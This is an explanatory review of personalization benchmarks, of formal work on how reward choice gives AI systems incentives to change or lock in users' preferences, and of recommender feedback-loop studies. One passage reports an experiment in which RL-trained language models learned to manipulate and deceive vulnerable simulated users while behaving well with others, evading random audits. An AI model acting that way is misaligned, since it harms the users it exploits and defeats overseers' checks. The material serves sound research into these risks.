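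Models can sometimes find the right answer to a multiple-choice question just by comparing the options. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in its own benchmark, RealPref. Models scored well above chance when they chose among four replies, but usually closer to chance when they judged whether a single reply suited the user. Guo and colleagues suspect that the models were picking the reply that differed from the other three.

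HorizonBench filters out questions that models can answer without the user's full history. Li and colleagues gave 45,006 candidate questions to five models without that history and kept only the 4,245 that all five got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 33% of the questions would have survived (0.8⁵). Only 9.4% did, so at least one model usually found the right reply without the full history.

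In the remaining questions, the reply that looks best without knowledge of the user tends to be wrong, so a model that ignores the history can score below chance. Ten of the 25 models in the main run scored below the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-5 scored only 15.4% even on preferences that had not changed. When the researchers also admitted questions that only three or four of the five filter models got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. A raw HorizonBench score is therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant would fail real users, and comparisons within the test are more informative.

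### What the 25 models got wrong

| | Average of 25 models | Best model (Claude Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 26.3% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy on unchanged preferences | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| Accuracy on changed preferences | 25.1% | 51.3% |
| Share of wrong answers that fit the outdated preference | 29.2% | 31.1% |

Every model was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. One of the four wrong replies fit the user's outdated preference, so a model that chose evenly among the wrong replies would pick that one in 25% of its errors. All 25 models picked it more often than that, 23 of them by more than chance would readily explain.

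But the average model also got 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, and those required no updating. Most of the difficulty must come from something other than updating, such as finding the relevant remark among thousands of turns.

The excess of outdated answers also comes mainly from the conversations and questions written by OpenAI's o3, one of three language models used to write the benchmark. On o3's questions, 38.2% of errors matched the outdated preference, compared with 25.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash's, which make up more than half the benchmark. The excess may therefore reflect how o3 wrote its questions as much as how the tested models handle change. The accuracy gap is better evidence, because it was between 2.5 and 2.9 points whichever model wrote the questions.

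### One sentence that states the change

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They varied how much of the history each model saw. In one version, the user also said outright that a preference had changed and what the new one was.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
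| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting the history to a few thousand words did not help, so its length was not the main obstacle. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 29.5) and by 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). A paraphrase that never named the new preference raised accuracy almost as much, so the models were not just matching words.

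When the models were given only the relevant conversations, about half of GPT-6 Astra's errors and more than half of Gemini 4 Argon's matched the outdated preference. This is stronger evidence of a failure to update than the main run provides. However, the earlier preference takes up more of such a short history, which may make the models more likely to give the outdated reply.

GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong even when the user stated the change, possibly because models have habits that a user's preferences don't override. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how people want an assistant to interact with them, found low pass rates for some preferences, such as terse answers, even when the assistant had been told what the user preferred.

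### Remembering a preference and updating it

Assistants often search long histories for passages that resemble the current question. This works for remembering what a user said, but may miss evidence of a change. For example, a conversation about winning an award doesn't mention how the user likes to be encouraged. In HorizonBench, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it had only the search results.

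*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates remembering from updating more directly. In one of its examples, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The evaluator then asks the model three questions. The first is whether the user still cycles to work, and the model passes if it notices the change. The second is what maintenance the bike needs, given that the user cycles every day, and the model passes if it rejects the outdated assumption. The third is what a good commuting plan for this week would be, and the model passes if it acts on the new situation without a reminder.

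The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the questions. When the old and new remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, the model detected 92% of the changes but rejected only 30% of the outdated assumptions. When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, these figures fell to 69% and 14%.

Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a system that stores notes about a user for a language model to use. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions with an outdated assumption, yet 99% of the answers to those questions were wrong. LightMem kept both the old and new notes and rarely marked the old ones as out of date.

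The researchers' prototype decides whether old notes are still valid whenever new information arrives. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. This suggests that much of the problem can be fixed, although the researchers designed the prototype for the kind of conflict in their benchmark. The prototype was also worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at acting on a change without a reminder.

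Two other benchmarks support the distinction. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents PersonaMem, which has 20 simulated users and four possible replies to each question. The wrong choices include outdated replies. The users often announce a change, such as now preferring Mediterranean food to Italian. The 15 models tested at the time averaged 62% on questions about how a preference had changed, but only 43% on recognising the latest preference. ICF-Bench uses 2,000 dialogues to test whether models can disregard information that should no longer count. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with better memories were not correspondingly better at this.

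An assistant can also be too quick to assume that a preference has changed. *Why Bother Me Again?* found that keeping notes in files helped an assistant follow changes over time, but didn't help it distinguish between two contexts in which the same person wanted different things. Someone who wants short answers at work and long ones at home has stable preferences that depend on context. Most life events in HorizonBench also don't change the user's preferences, so an assistant that assumed a change after each event would usually be wrong. In practice, an assistant could ask the user, but it can't do so in a test that requires it to pick one of five prewritten replies.

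### Following a change and helping with one

All of these benchmarks except RealPref drop the static-preference assumption. In RealPref, each preference forms once and then stays the same, and the benchmark tests whether a model remembers it and can extend it to related topics, such as from eco-friendly cosmetics to cleaning products. The other benchmarks reward a system for keeping up with changes in a user's preferences, but not for helping to cause them.

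| Benchmark | Where changes come from | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | Generated life events | Choosing the reply that fits the new preference |
| PersonaMem | Events in a life story written in advance | Recalling changes and choosing replies that fit the user's present situation |
| RealPref | No later changes | Remembering a preference and applying it more widely |
| STALE | Outside events, surroundings and the user's own decisions | Noticing a change, rejecting outdated assumptions and acting on the new situation |
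| ICF-Bench | Later information that overrides earlier information | Disregarding what no longer applies and keeping the rest |

When a benchmark scripts a user's preferences in advance, the assistant's recommendations cannot change them. Suppose the viewer from earlier sections tells an assistant in March that she would like to learn to enjoy history documentaries, and in April she asks what to watch that evening. If she still prefers thrillers in the script, a thriller is correct and a documentary about a famous bank robbery is wrong, even if it would have led her to enjoy the genre. If she becomes a fan of documentaries after a scripted trip to Rome, a documentary is correct, but the assistant had no part in the change.

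Some tests come closer to giving models credit for helping users. One type of question in PersonaMem has the user ask for something new, such as a restaurant they haven't tried. However, a correct answer only has to fit the user's current preferences, and the test doesn't check whether the user comes to like the suggestion. The models tested averaged 18% on these questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

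The nearest exception is *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers that simulates 200 people from more than a million records of social media activity. A user can tell the system to show more of a topic, show less of it or step outside their usual interests. The evaluator then checks whether the system still follows the request a day, three days and a week later. A recommender could earn credit for showing the viewer documentaries she had asked for, and the credit would be the same whether she grew to love them or gave up after ten minutes.

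The main feed-ranking task in PersonaMem-v3 is still a held-out test, in which the system must rank a post the user soon engaged with above 15 others. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and draws each simulated user from the pool, so an apparent change of taste could be a switch from one person's activity to another's.

None of these benchmarks tests whether users would endorse their new preferences on reflection. If a script described a viewer who wanted only thrillers because her job drained her, an assistant would get full marks for supplying them, even if she still hoped to want something else.

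Because the script is fixed in advance, every system faces the same user, and none can raise its score by changing what the user wants, as Alice's assistant did in the earlier example. If the simulated user could respond to the assistant, a test could credit the assistant for helping the user change, but its designers would need a way to tell help from manipulation.

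## What optimising for a fixed reward does to users

Unlike the scripted users in these benchmarks, real users respond to what a system shows them. Developers also use rewards to train systems as well as to test them. If changing users is the easiest way to increase the reward, training will tend to favour systems that change them.

In their 2024 paper on changing and influenceable rewards, Carroll and colleagues worked out which behaviour such training would favour. The example of Alice, whose assistant reassured her until she no longer wanted to eat well, comes from the same paper. The paper's results are mathematical and use small invented examples, so they are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

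### A model in which the system can change the user

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), which adds the person's evaluative state, written θ. It covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A DR-MDP has five parts:

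- *S*, the possible situations
- Θ, the evaluative states the person could be in
- *A*, the actions open to the system
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the chance that action *a* leads to situation *s*′ and evaluative state θ′, starting from *s* and θ
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward for that step as judged by someone in state θ

The rule *T* describes how both the person and the world change, so every action may affect both. To separate shifts the system induces from drift that would have happened anyway, Carroll and colleagues compare θ under the system with what θ would have been if the system had done nothing. "Doing nothing" is hard to define for a recommender, because it has to show something.

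A person in one state can also judge events that happen in another. Someone who despises conspiracy theories can say how they feel now about being shown them later, after being converted. The same course of events can therefore have several scores, depending on which state the person judges it from.

An engineer could try to avoid this by making θ part of the situation and using a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can always represent the problem this way if its situations record the full history. The proof assumes that someone has already decided how to score a whole course of events.

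### Three ways to score the same events

Suppose a system interacts with a person for *H* steps, numbered 0 to *H* − 1. The three most familiar ways to score the result differ only in whose judgement they use.

| Who judges | Total score | Similar training practice |
|---|---|---|
| The initial self | Σ *R*_θ₀(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) | Fitting a reward model to someone's current preferences, then using it to train a system over long interactions |
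| The self at each moment (real-time reward) | Σ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) | Training a recommender by reinforcement learning on clicks and other engagement |
| The final self | Σ *R*_θ_H(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) | RLHF in which people judge an answer after reading it |

Each scoring method has an advantage. Scoring by a user's initial preferences seems to give a system no reason to change anyone. Real-time scoring relies on the judgement of the person having the experience. Final scoring allows for hindsight, which made ratings more reliable in the simulated shopping study described earlier.

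Carroll and colleagues test these intuitions on an example user, Bob. At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unconverted Bob's reward | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob's reward | +100 | −100 |

The rewards for doing nothing come from a companion example with the same mathematics, in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise.

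Over five steps, starting with an unconverted Bob, the totals are:

| Who judges | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | −500 | +50 |
| Bob at each moment | +300 | +50 |
| Final Bob | +500 | +50 |

Under real-time scoring, the first step scores −100 because Bob is still unconverted, and each of the other four scores +100. Converting him therefore raises the total reward if there are at least three steps. Under final scoring, converting him raises the reward even with a single step, because the score uses his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. Only scoring by Bob's initial preferences avoids rewarding his conversion.

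A similar dispute exists over nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without restricting them. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal by Paul and Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. They also cite Pettigrew's objection that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement. Pettigrew's stronger test requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it, and converting Bob would fail that test.

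### A defence of real-time reward

Someone committed to real-time reward could accept the result. If Bob really loses 100 once and gains 100 every day afterwards, perhaps he is better off converted. If the unconverted Bob objected more strongly than that, he should have reported a larger loss.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this would start an endless contest. The unconverted Bob could choose a loss large enough to rule out conversion, the converted Bob could raise his gains to restore it, and so on. The defence also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which the model doesn't guarantee.

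Real-time scoring, which rates each step by the person's preferences at that step, can favour influence that the person doesn't want either before or after being influenced. In one counterexample, a person initially gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, the same person gives 25 and 20, so they still prefer to be left alone. Over five steps, leaving the person alone earns 25 points, but influencing them for four steps and stopping at the last earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85.

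How bad this is depends on what the extra 20 points mean. Some people would welcome the change if the person has become much happier, but the gain is an illusion if the person has merely started to give higher marks. Click counts can't distinguish these cases, since a person may click more without being any happier.

### How a fixed reward causes lock-in

Now suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences. Under those initial preferences, showing him conspiracy theories for five steps earns +500 and doing nothing earns −500. The same rule that stopped the system from converting him in the earlier case now leads it to keep him a conspiracy theorist.

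The other two rules would also keep him there. But if Bob loses interest on the third day for reasons of his own, scoring by the initial self still uses his preferences from the first day. The best policy is then to convert him back, even though he now hates the material. This is lock-in, in which a system keeps a person's preferences where they were when it learned them.

Lock-in can also happen when a system keeps a person from discovering something they would enjoy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person cooking together in a video game, where the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. At first the person cares only about delivering finished dishes. While passing the onions, they could drop one into a pot with almost no extra effort, which would also raise the team's score. But they would then start to like handling onions and deliver fewer dishes. The robot's reward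 depends on how much the person originally liked delivering dishes, so it does best by standing in their way.

The viewer with 190 thrillers could face the same obstacle. Training a system on a reward fitted to her thriller years would favour withholding a good documentary if watching it might lead her to want fewer thrillers. This would be true even if the reward did not penalise documentaries, because fewer thriller nights in future would lower the total reward.

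### How a fixed reward can change a person

Optimising for a fixed reward can still change people, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he dislikes the life.

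Judged by Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep him one, even though this removes the ambition the policy serves. Once he is a poet, his real-time reward is −10 at each step. Lowering it to −1,000 would not change the policy, because only his initial preferences count towards the score. Optimising for a reward fixed at the start can therefore leave someone arbitrarily unhappy.

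Final scoring produces an odder result. The best policy encourages Derek until the last step and then stops, so that he admires poets again when he looks back.

In another of the paper's examples, a trusting reader gives clickbait a higher reward than ordinary news, but reading it makes the reader disillusioned. A system that keeps using the trusting reader's reward will serve clickbait indefinitely, even after the reader has lost that trust.

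The entrenchment claim, that choosing systems by static tests keeps people's preferences from changing, therefore holds only when the actions a fixed reward scores highest also preserve the preferences it encodes, as with a converted Bob. When those actions change the person, as with Derek, optimising the reward moves them away from those preferences. Basing the reward on the viewer's ideal preferences instead of her actual ones would not remove the danger. If she turned out to find documentaries tedious, a system rewarded for fulfilling her original wish would keep recommending them.

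### Why retraining may not help

An obvious remedy is to relearn the person's preferences at regular intervals. Carroll and colleagues examine what would happen if a system always planned by the person's current preferences, which amounts to retraining at every step.

| Person | Reward fixed at the start | Reward updated at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Unconverted Bob | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
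| Converted Bob | Keeps him converted | Keeps him converted |
| Converted Bob who changes his mind by himself | Converts him back | Leaves him alone |
| Derek once he is an unhappy poet | Keeps encouraging him | Stops encouraging him |

Retraining helps in the last two rows because new data correct an out-of-date reward. It does not help Bob if he stays converted, because the system itself maintains his new preference and he sincerely asks for more of the same each time.

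Something similar could happen to a whole group. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a chatbot that learns what its users believe and passes the combined view back to them. The users treat its answers as independent evidence, although their own opinions are part of those answers. They therefore count their own beliefs twice, and the chatbot learns from the result. In the model, users and chatbot are certain to become confident of something false when

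(number of users) × (chatbot's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the chatbot) > 1

With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product of the three numbers is exactly 1, so slightly more trust would cross the threshold. Below it, users' own observations eventually lead them all to the truth. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it gets larger, and that fact-checking counteracts the feedback loop, so the product may not exceed 1 in practice.

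They also looked for signs of the loop in about 840,000 logged chatbot conversations. By their main measure, the trend in the variety of value-laden ideas in users' messages turned downwards at each of three model updates. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed individual heavy users, the effect of updates on this measure fell just short of statistical significance. They call the evidence early-stage, and it concerns the variety of ideas across a population rather than whether any one person's tastes were stuck. Their model is more useful here because it explains how frequent retraining could strengthen a shared error.

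### Planning for fewer steps, or more

Because converting Bob increases reward only from the third step, a developer might limit the system's optimisation horizon, the number of steps it plans ahead, to one or two. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer to carry out, and it leaves fewer steps for later reward to make up for an early loss.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this worry about long horizons. They consider a person with two possible evaluative states, where the system can permanently change the person from one to the other and its actions have predictable effects. If the average long-run reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, causing the change always scores higher under real-time scoring once the horizon is long enough, even if the original self would have objected.

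Optimising over a short horizon can overlook later harms. Clickbait is the best choice for a system that optimises only for the next click, while a longer horizon also takes into account readers' later disillusionment. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also reward other kinds of influence, such as building a habit that takes weeks to form.

Steadily lengthening or shortening the planning horizon does not always lead to the best one. In one constructed example, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points on the third and one point less on each step after that.

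| Steps planned | Total from influencing | Total from leaving alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influencing the user scores higher than not influencing them only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who lengthened the horizon from 5 to 10 steps would introduce the problem, and one who lengthened it from 10 to 20 would remove it.

A system's real horizon is also hard to know. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the whole viewing session would last. It considered one choice at a time, but the session's length depended on later choices too. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system, collects new data and retrains it, the system will come to behave as if it had planned the whole session. The argument requires accurate predictions and users whose behaviour follows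 stable rules, so real systems may fall well short of such planning. Still, a developer who judges the horizon only by the training code could badly underestimate it.

### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Several are designed to limit influence directly, for example by judging events as the person would have judged them without the system, or by forbidding any departure from how the person would have changed anyway. Either approach means giving up on helping people change in ways they would not have managed alone.

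The strictest standard is their own, which they call ParetoUD. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward from policy π, with the same self θ judging every step. The Pareto condition then removes any policy if another policy would be better for one self and no worse for the others.

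For Bob, only inaction qualifies, because each showing of conspiracy theories scores −100 under the preferences he had before conversion, while doing nothing scores +10. Diana's numbers are identical, so only inaction qualifies for her too, although many people would want a system to at least consider nudging her to be more active.

ParetoUD sometimes allows action. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. It always satisfies the first requirement, but it fails the second in Taylor's case because every self judges both careers better. Their practical complaint is still sound, because ParetoUD leads to inaction, or the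 system's default, in four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues tabulate the best policies.

Whether ParetoUD would allow a recommender to introduce the viewer to documentaries gradually would depend on how developers measured her rewards. If they asked what she wanted for herself, her earlier self, who hopes to enjoy documentaries, and her later self, who has learned to, might both approve. If they measured how much she enjoyed each evening, her earlier self, still a thriller fan, would rate the first few documentaries below another thriller, and ParetoUD would rule them out.

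Kanwal and Tran suggest improving a person's estimated well-being within set limits. One limit is that the person must not look back on everything that happened with too much regret. They leave this judgement to the person's final self, so Bob would pass if he had been converted and was content. Protection therefore has to come from their other limits, such as how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and setting those again raises the question of which shifts to allow.

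### How well the model describes real training

Chatbots aren't trained on a reward table like Bob's. Carroll and colleagues describe the match between real methods and their objectives as approximate, and it depends heavily on modelling choices.

RLHF alone can fit three different objectives. If each step is one token (a short piece of text), annotators judge the steps after reading the full answer, which resembles final scoring. If each step is a whole answer, standard RLHF has a horizon of one, because it raises the score of one answer at a time. If developers first learn what a user wants and then train the chatbot over long simulated conversations, the result is closer to scoring by the initial self. The three objectives favour different treatment of Bob, so it would be too strong to conclude that RLHF converts him.

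The match also requires that the information available to the system reveal the person's evaluative state, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training cover enough kinds of people and situations. Real reward models pool undated judgements from many people, so the result may not match any self that a real person could become. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a mixture would still create incentives to influence people, because Derek's problem can arise with any fixed reward. This is plausible, but the strength of those incentives is unknown.

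In standard RLHF, the reward comes from annotators, who may not be the users, so any incentive is to influence the annotators. An answer that briefly flatters an annotator may later flatter users too, but that differs greatly from changing someone's tastes over several months. Recommenders fit the model better because the people who click are the people the system can change. However, Carroll and colleagues note that most deployed recommenders optimised only the immediate response.

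Experimental evidence supports part of the theory. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. An auditor who checked 20 users at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The experiment is strong evidence that training can find and exploit vulnerability, but because the researchers built that vulnerability into their simulated users, it is weak evidence of how many real people would be affected.

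Held-out tests fit the model least well because, as with scripted users, a recommender cannot raise its score by changing the people in the log. This protects against the kind of influence that real-time and final scoring reward. The protection weakens once a company deploys the winning recommender, because the next log will record people whom that recommender has influenced. Choosing a system from each new log then works much like retraining. The choice can follow a user who changes independently, but if the last system made Bob a conspiracy theorist, the next test will favour one that serves him conspiracy theories.

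Picking the best of ten finished recommenders also optimises the score less strongly. The policies in these examples are the best possible ones for their scores, computed with an exact model of how Bob will react. A company choosing among ten recommenders may have none that would convert Bob or keep his preferences from changing.

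## Evidence on whether recommenders narrow or fix tastes

In a mathematical model, optimising for a fixed reward can hold a person's preferences in place. Researchers have used simulations and experiments to study whether recommenders also do this to real people. Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different outcomes as one.

| Outcome | What it means | How researchers could measure it |
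|---|---|---|
| Narrower exposure | The service shows a person fewer kinds of item | Count the kinds of item on the screen |
| Narrower consumption | The person plays or reads fewer kinds of item | Count the kinds of item played |
| Changed preference | The person would choose differently from the same options | Offer the same options before and after, outside the service |

A service that stops showing a viewer documentaries narrows her exposure at once. She can still search for them, so her consumption may stay the same. Even if she watches none for a year, she may like them as much as before.

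The entrenchment claim, that choosing systems by static tests keeps people's preferences from changing, is especially hard to test because entrenchment means that a change does not happen. Researchers can detect the missing change only by comparing people who used the system with similar people who did not.

### How the feedback loop works

A company trains a recommender on a usage log, and the recommender picks what to show users, who mostly choose from what they see. Their choices go into the log, which the company uses to retrain the recommender and to score possible replacements. With each round, the recommender has influenced more of the log.

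Suppose a viewer likes thrillers and documentaries equally and plays 20% of the titles she is shown in each genre. By chance, her log starts with six thrillers and four documentaries. The recommender shows her 50 titles a month, 80% of them from the genre that leads in her log. Each month, she sees 40 thrillers and plays eight, and sees ten documentaries and plays two. After a year, her log contains 102 thrillers and 28 documentaries, so the share of thrillers has risen from 60% to 78%.

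What she is shown and what she watches now lean heavily towards thrillers, but her taste hasn't changed. A test on randomly held-out films would increasingly favour thrillers. If a list of the right genre always contains the hidden film, a list of only thrillers would score 0.60 at the start and 0.78 a year later.

Display records of the kind Jeunen suggests would reveal the mistake, because she played one in five of the films she was shown in each genre. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) argues more generally that a system avoids the loop if it estimates how recommending an item affects its ratings, instead of taking the collected ratings at face value.

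### A simulation with fixed tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop with 100 artificial users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item they hadn't picked before. The choice depended on the user's tastes and on how high the recommender ranked the item. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that recommended what each user would enjoy most.

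The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two people have each picked 50 items and share 10, their overlap is 10/90, or 0.11. When the researchers trained each recommender only once, similar users briefly overlapped a little more than they would have with ideal recommendations, then returned to that level. When they retrained in each of 90 rounds, the overlap rose above the ideal level for all four common recommenders and kept growing. Users' enjoyment of their choices did not rise to match, and those who enjoyed their choices least tended to have the most excess overlap.

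The result depends partly on which users the researchers compare. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender rated as most similar, so the pairs could change whenever the recommender was retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) defined the pairs differently in a largely unchanged simulation and did not find that every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. But Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids the problem of changing pairs, and all four common recommenders still increased the overlap.

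This is reasonable evidence that retraining can make people's consumption more alike even when their tastes stay different. It doesn't establish that any one person consumed fewer kinds of item, because the overlap score doesn't measure that. It also can't show an effect on preferences, because the researchers held preferences fixed.

### Simulations in which tastes change

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose interests change. Clicking an item changes a user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, which varies between items, and ignoring the item changes interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. For some items, a click lowers interest.

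When clicking an item makes it more appealing, a user whose interest starts at 1 clicks 73% of the time, so this mild liking tends to grow without limit. A user who starts at −1 clicks 27% of the time, so this mild dislike tends to deepen.

The researchers ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps, showing five of 100 items at each step. Users' interests drifted towards extremes with all five, though only slowly when the recommender picked at random. The other four recommenders soon concentrated on about five items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn from clicks.

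Adding a little random error to the exact recommender sped up the drift, because the error helped it come across items whose appeal grew faster. Larger errors slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items could stop it for recommenders that explored, but not for the exact recommender.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that people never tire of what they like. The model also makes acquired tastes unlikely, since a viewer who is mildly bored by documentaries will usually ignore them and like them less each time. In the simulation, the recommender narrows what people see, but it pushes their preferences away from where they started instead of entrenching them.

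A different psychological assumption can reverse the forecast. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), engagement can rise if people come to like whatever they see often. But if people respond to how much better an item is than they expected, a pleasant surprise strengthens their preference at first, then their expectations rise and both preference and engagement decline.

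### Knight's model of familiarity and boredom

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto modelled acquired taste and boredom by assuming that people enjoy a style more as they become familiar with it, then less once they have had too much. A viewer might rate her first few documentaries 3 out of 10, her tenth 8 and her hundredth 4. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight explains two ways in which a recommender that maximises engagement can serve such people badly.

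A recommender's tests may end before people have had time to acquire a taste, as in the earlier example of a feed that was half documentaries. The recommender can also treat engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignore the effect of its own past recommendations. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes one resulting pattern. The recommender shows a good item until people are sick of it, and alternates it with a worse item just often enough to confirm the worse item's low rating. It never learns that people would enjoy the good item again after a rest. Its predictions keep coming true because it creates the conditions for them, which Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium.

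In the model, people are most satisfied in the long run when the recommender makes a moderate amount of prediction error. The errors give people a break from overplayed items and enough exposure to unfamiliar ones to start enjoying them. Too much error makes people worse off because the recommender loses useful information about what they like.

Jiang and colleagues found that a little error made matters worse, but this is compatible with Knight's result. Jiang's simulated users never got bored, so resting an item had no benefit. Jiang's team also measured how far interests moved from their starting point, whereas Knight measured satisfaction. A viewer who came to love documentaries would count as a problem on Jiang's measure but could count as a success on Knight's.

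Knight's result is a good argument against judging a recommender only by how well it predicts immediate engagement. It is a weaker argument for making predictions worse, because a company could get the same benefit by reserving some slots for unfamiliar items. Knight recommends more exploration of this kind, longer tests, and models that account for what people have already seen.

The evidence is entirely theoretical. Dolan reports that Knight ran 1,000 simulated trials with no human participants. Knight's suggestion that a modern algorithm would have stopped promoting hip-hop in 1978 is a thought experiment.

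### How closely simulated users match real ones

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, checked simulated users against real people, using two years of film ratings from 2,461 MovieLens users. They combined five recommenders with 14 rules for how a person chooses from a list, such as taking the top two films or picking at random.

With the best combination, a user's simulated and real choices had a film in common in only about 4% of months. The test is demanding, because users rated about two films a month out of nearly 14,000. The mix of genres matched much better, with similarity of up to 0.87, where 1 means identical. But the simulated and real histories both included the same earlier year of real ratings, which raised the score. The best rule reached 0.86 even with random recommendations.

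No rule was best for more than about a quarter of users, so a simulation that gives everyone the same rule misrepresents many people.

In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), the same researchers followed the music listening of 1,262 people aged 12 to 25 at the start. Assuming that people favour genres they have heard often or recently, they fitted a choice rule to each person's behaviour over six months, then simulated four more years. They counted only artists who were new to the listener.

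| Thirteen-year-olds at the start | First four weeks | After a year | At about 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of simulated and real genre mix | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Alternative music, simulated | 21.1% | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| Alternative music, real | 17.1% | 15.7% | 12.9% |

The match worsened at every age, mostly during the first two years. Real listeners' later choices had an average similarity of 0.632 to their starting tastes. The simulation made tastes look slightly more fixed than they were with one recommender (0.646) and slightly less fixed with the other (0.617).

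These studies give good reason to distrust a simulation's forecast of how much a service will narrow someone's tastes over several years. Simulations are still useful for working out what follows from an assumption, as Knight does with boredom.

The real data are also evidence against a strong form of the entrenchment claim. Most listeners gradually moved away from their original mix of genres, and younger listeners tended to move further. Without a comparison group, the data cannot show whether recommendations sped up or slowed this shift.

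### The Spotify podcast experiment

Some of the best evidence on consumption comes from a randomised experiment on Spotify. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home page offered them ten podcasts. One group saw podcasts chosen by a model that used their music listening and demographic details. The other saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

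The personalised group played 28.9% more podcasts on average. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is 0 if all of a person's listening is in one category and rises as it spreads more evenly over more categories. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group.

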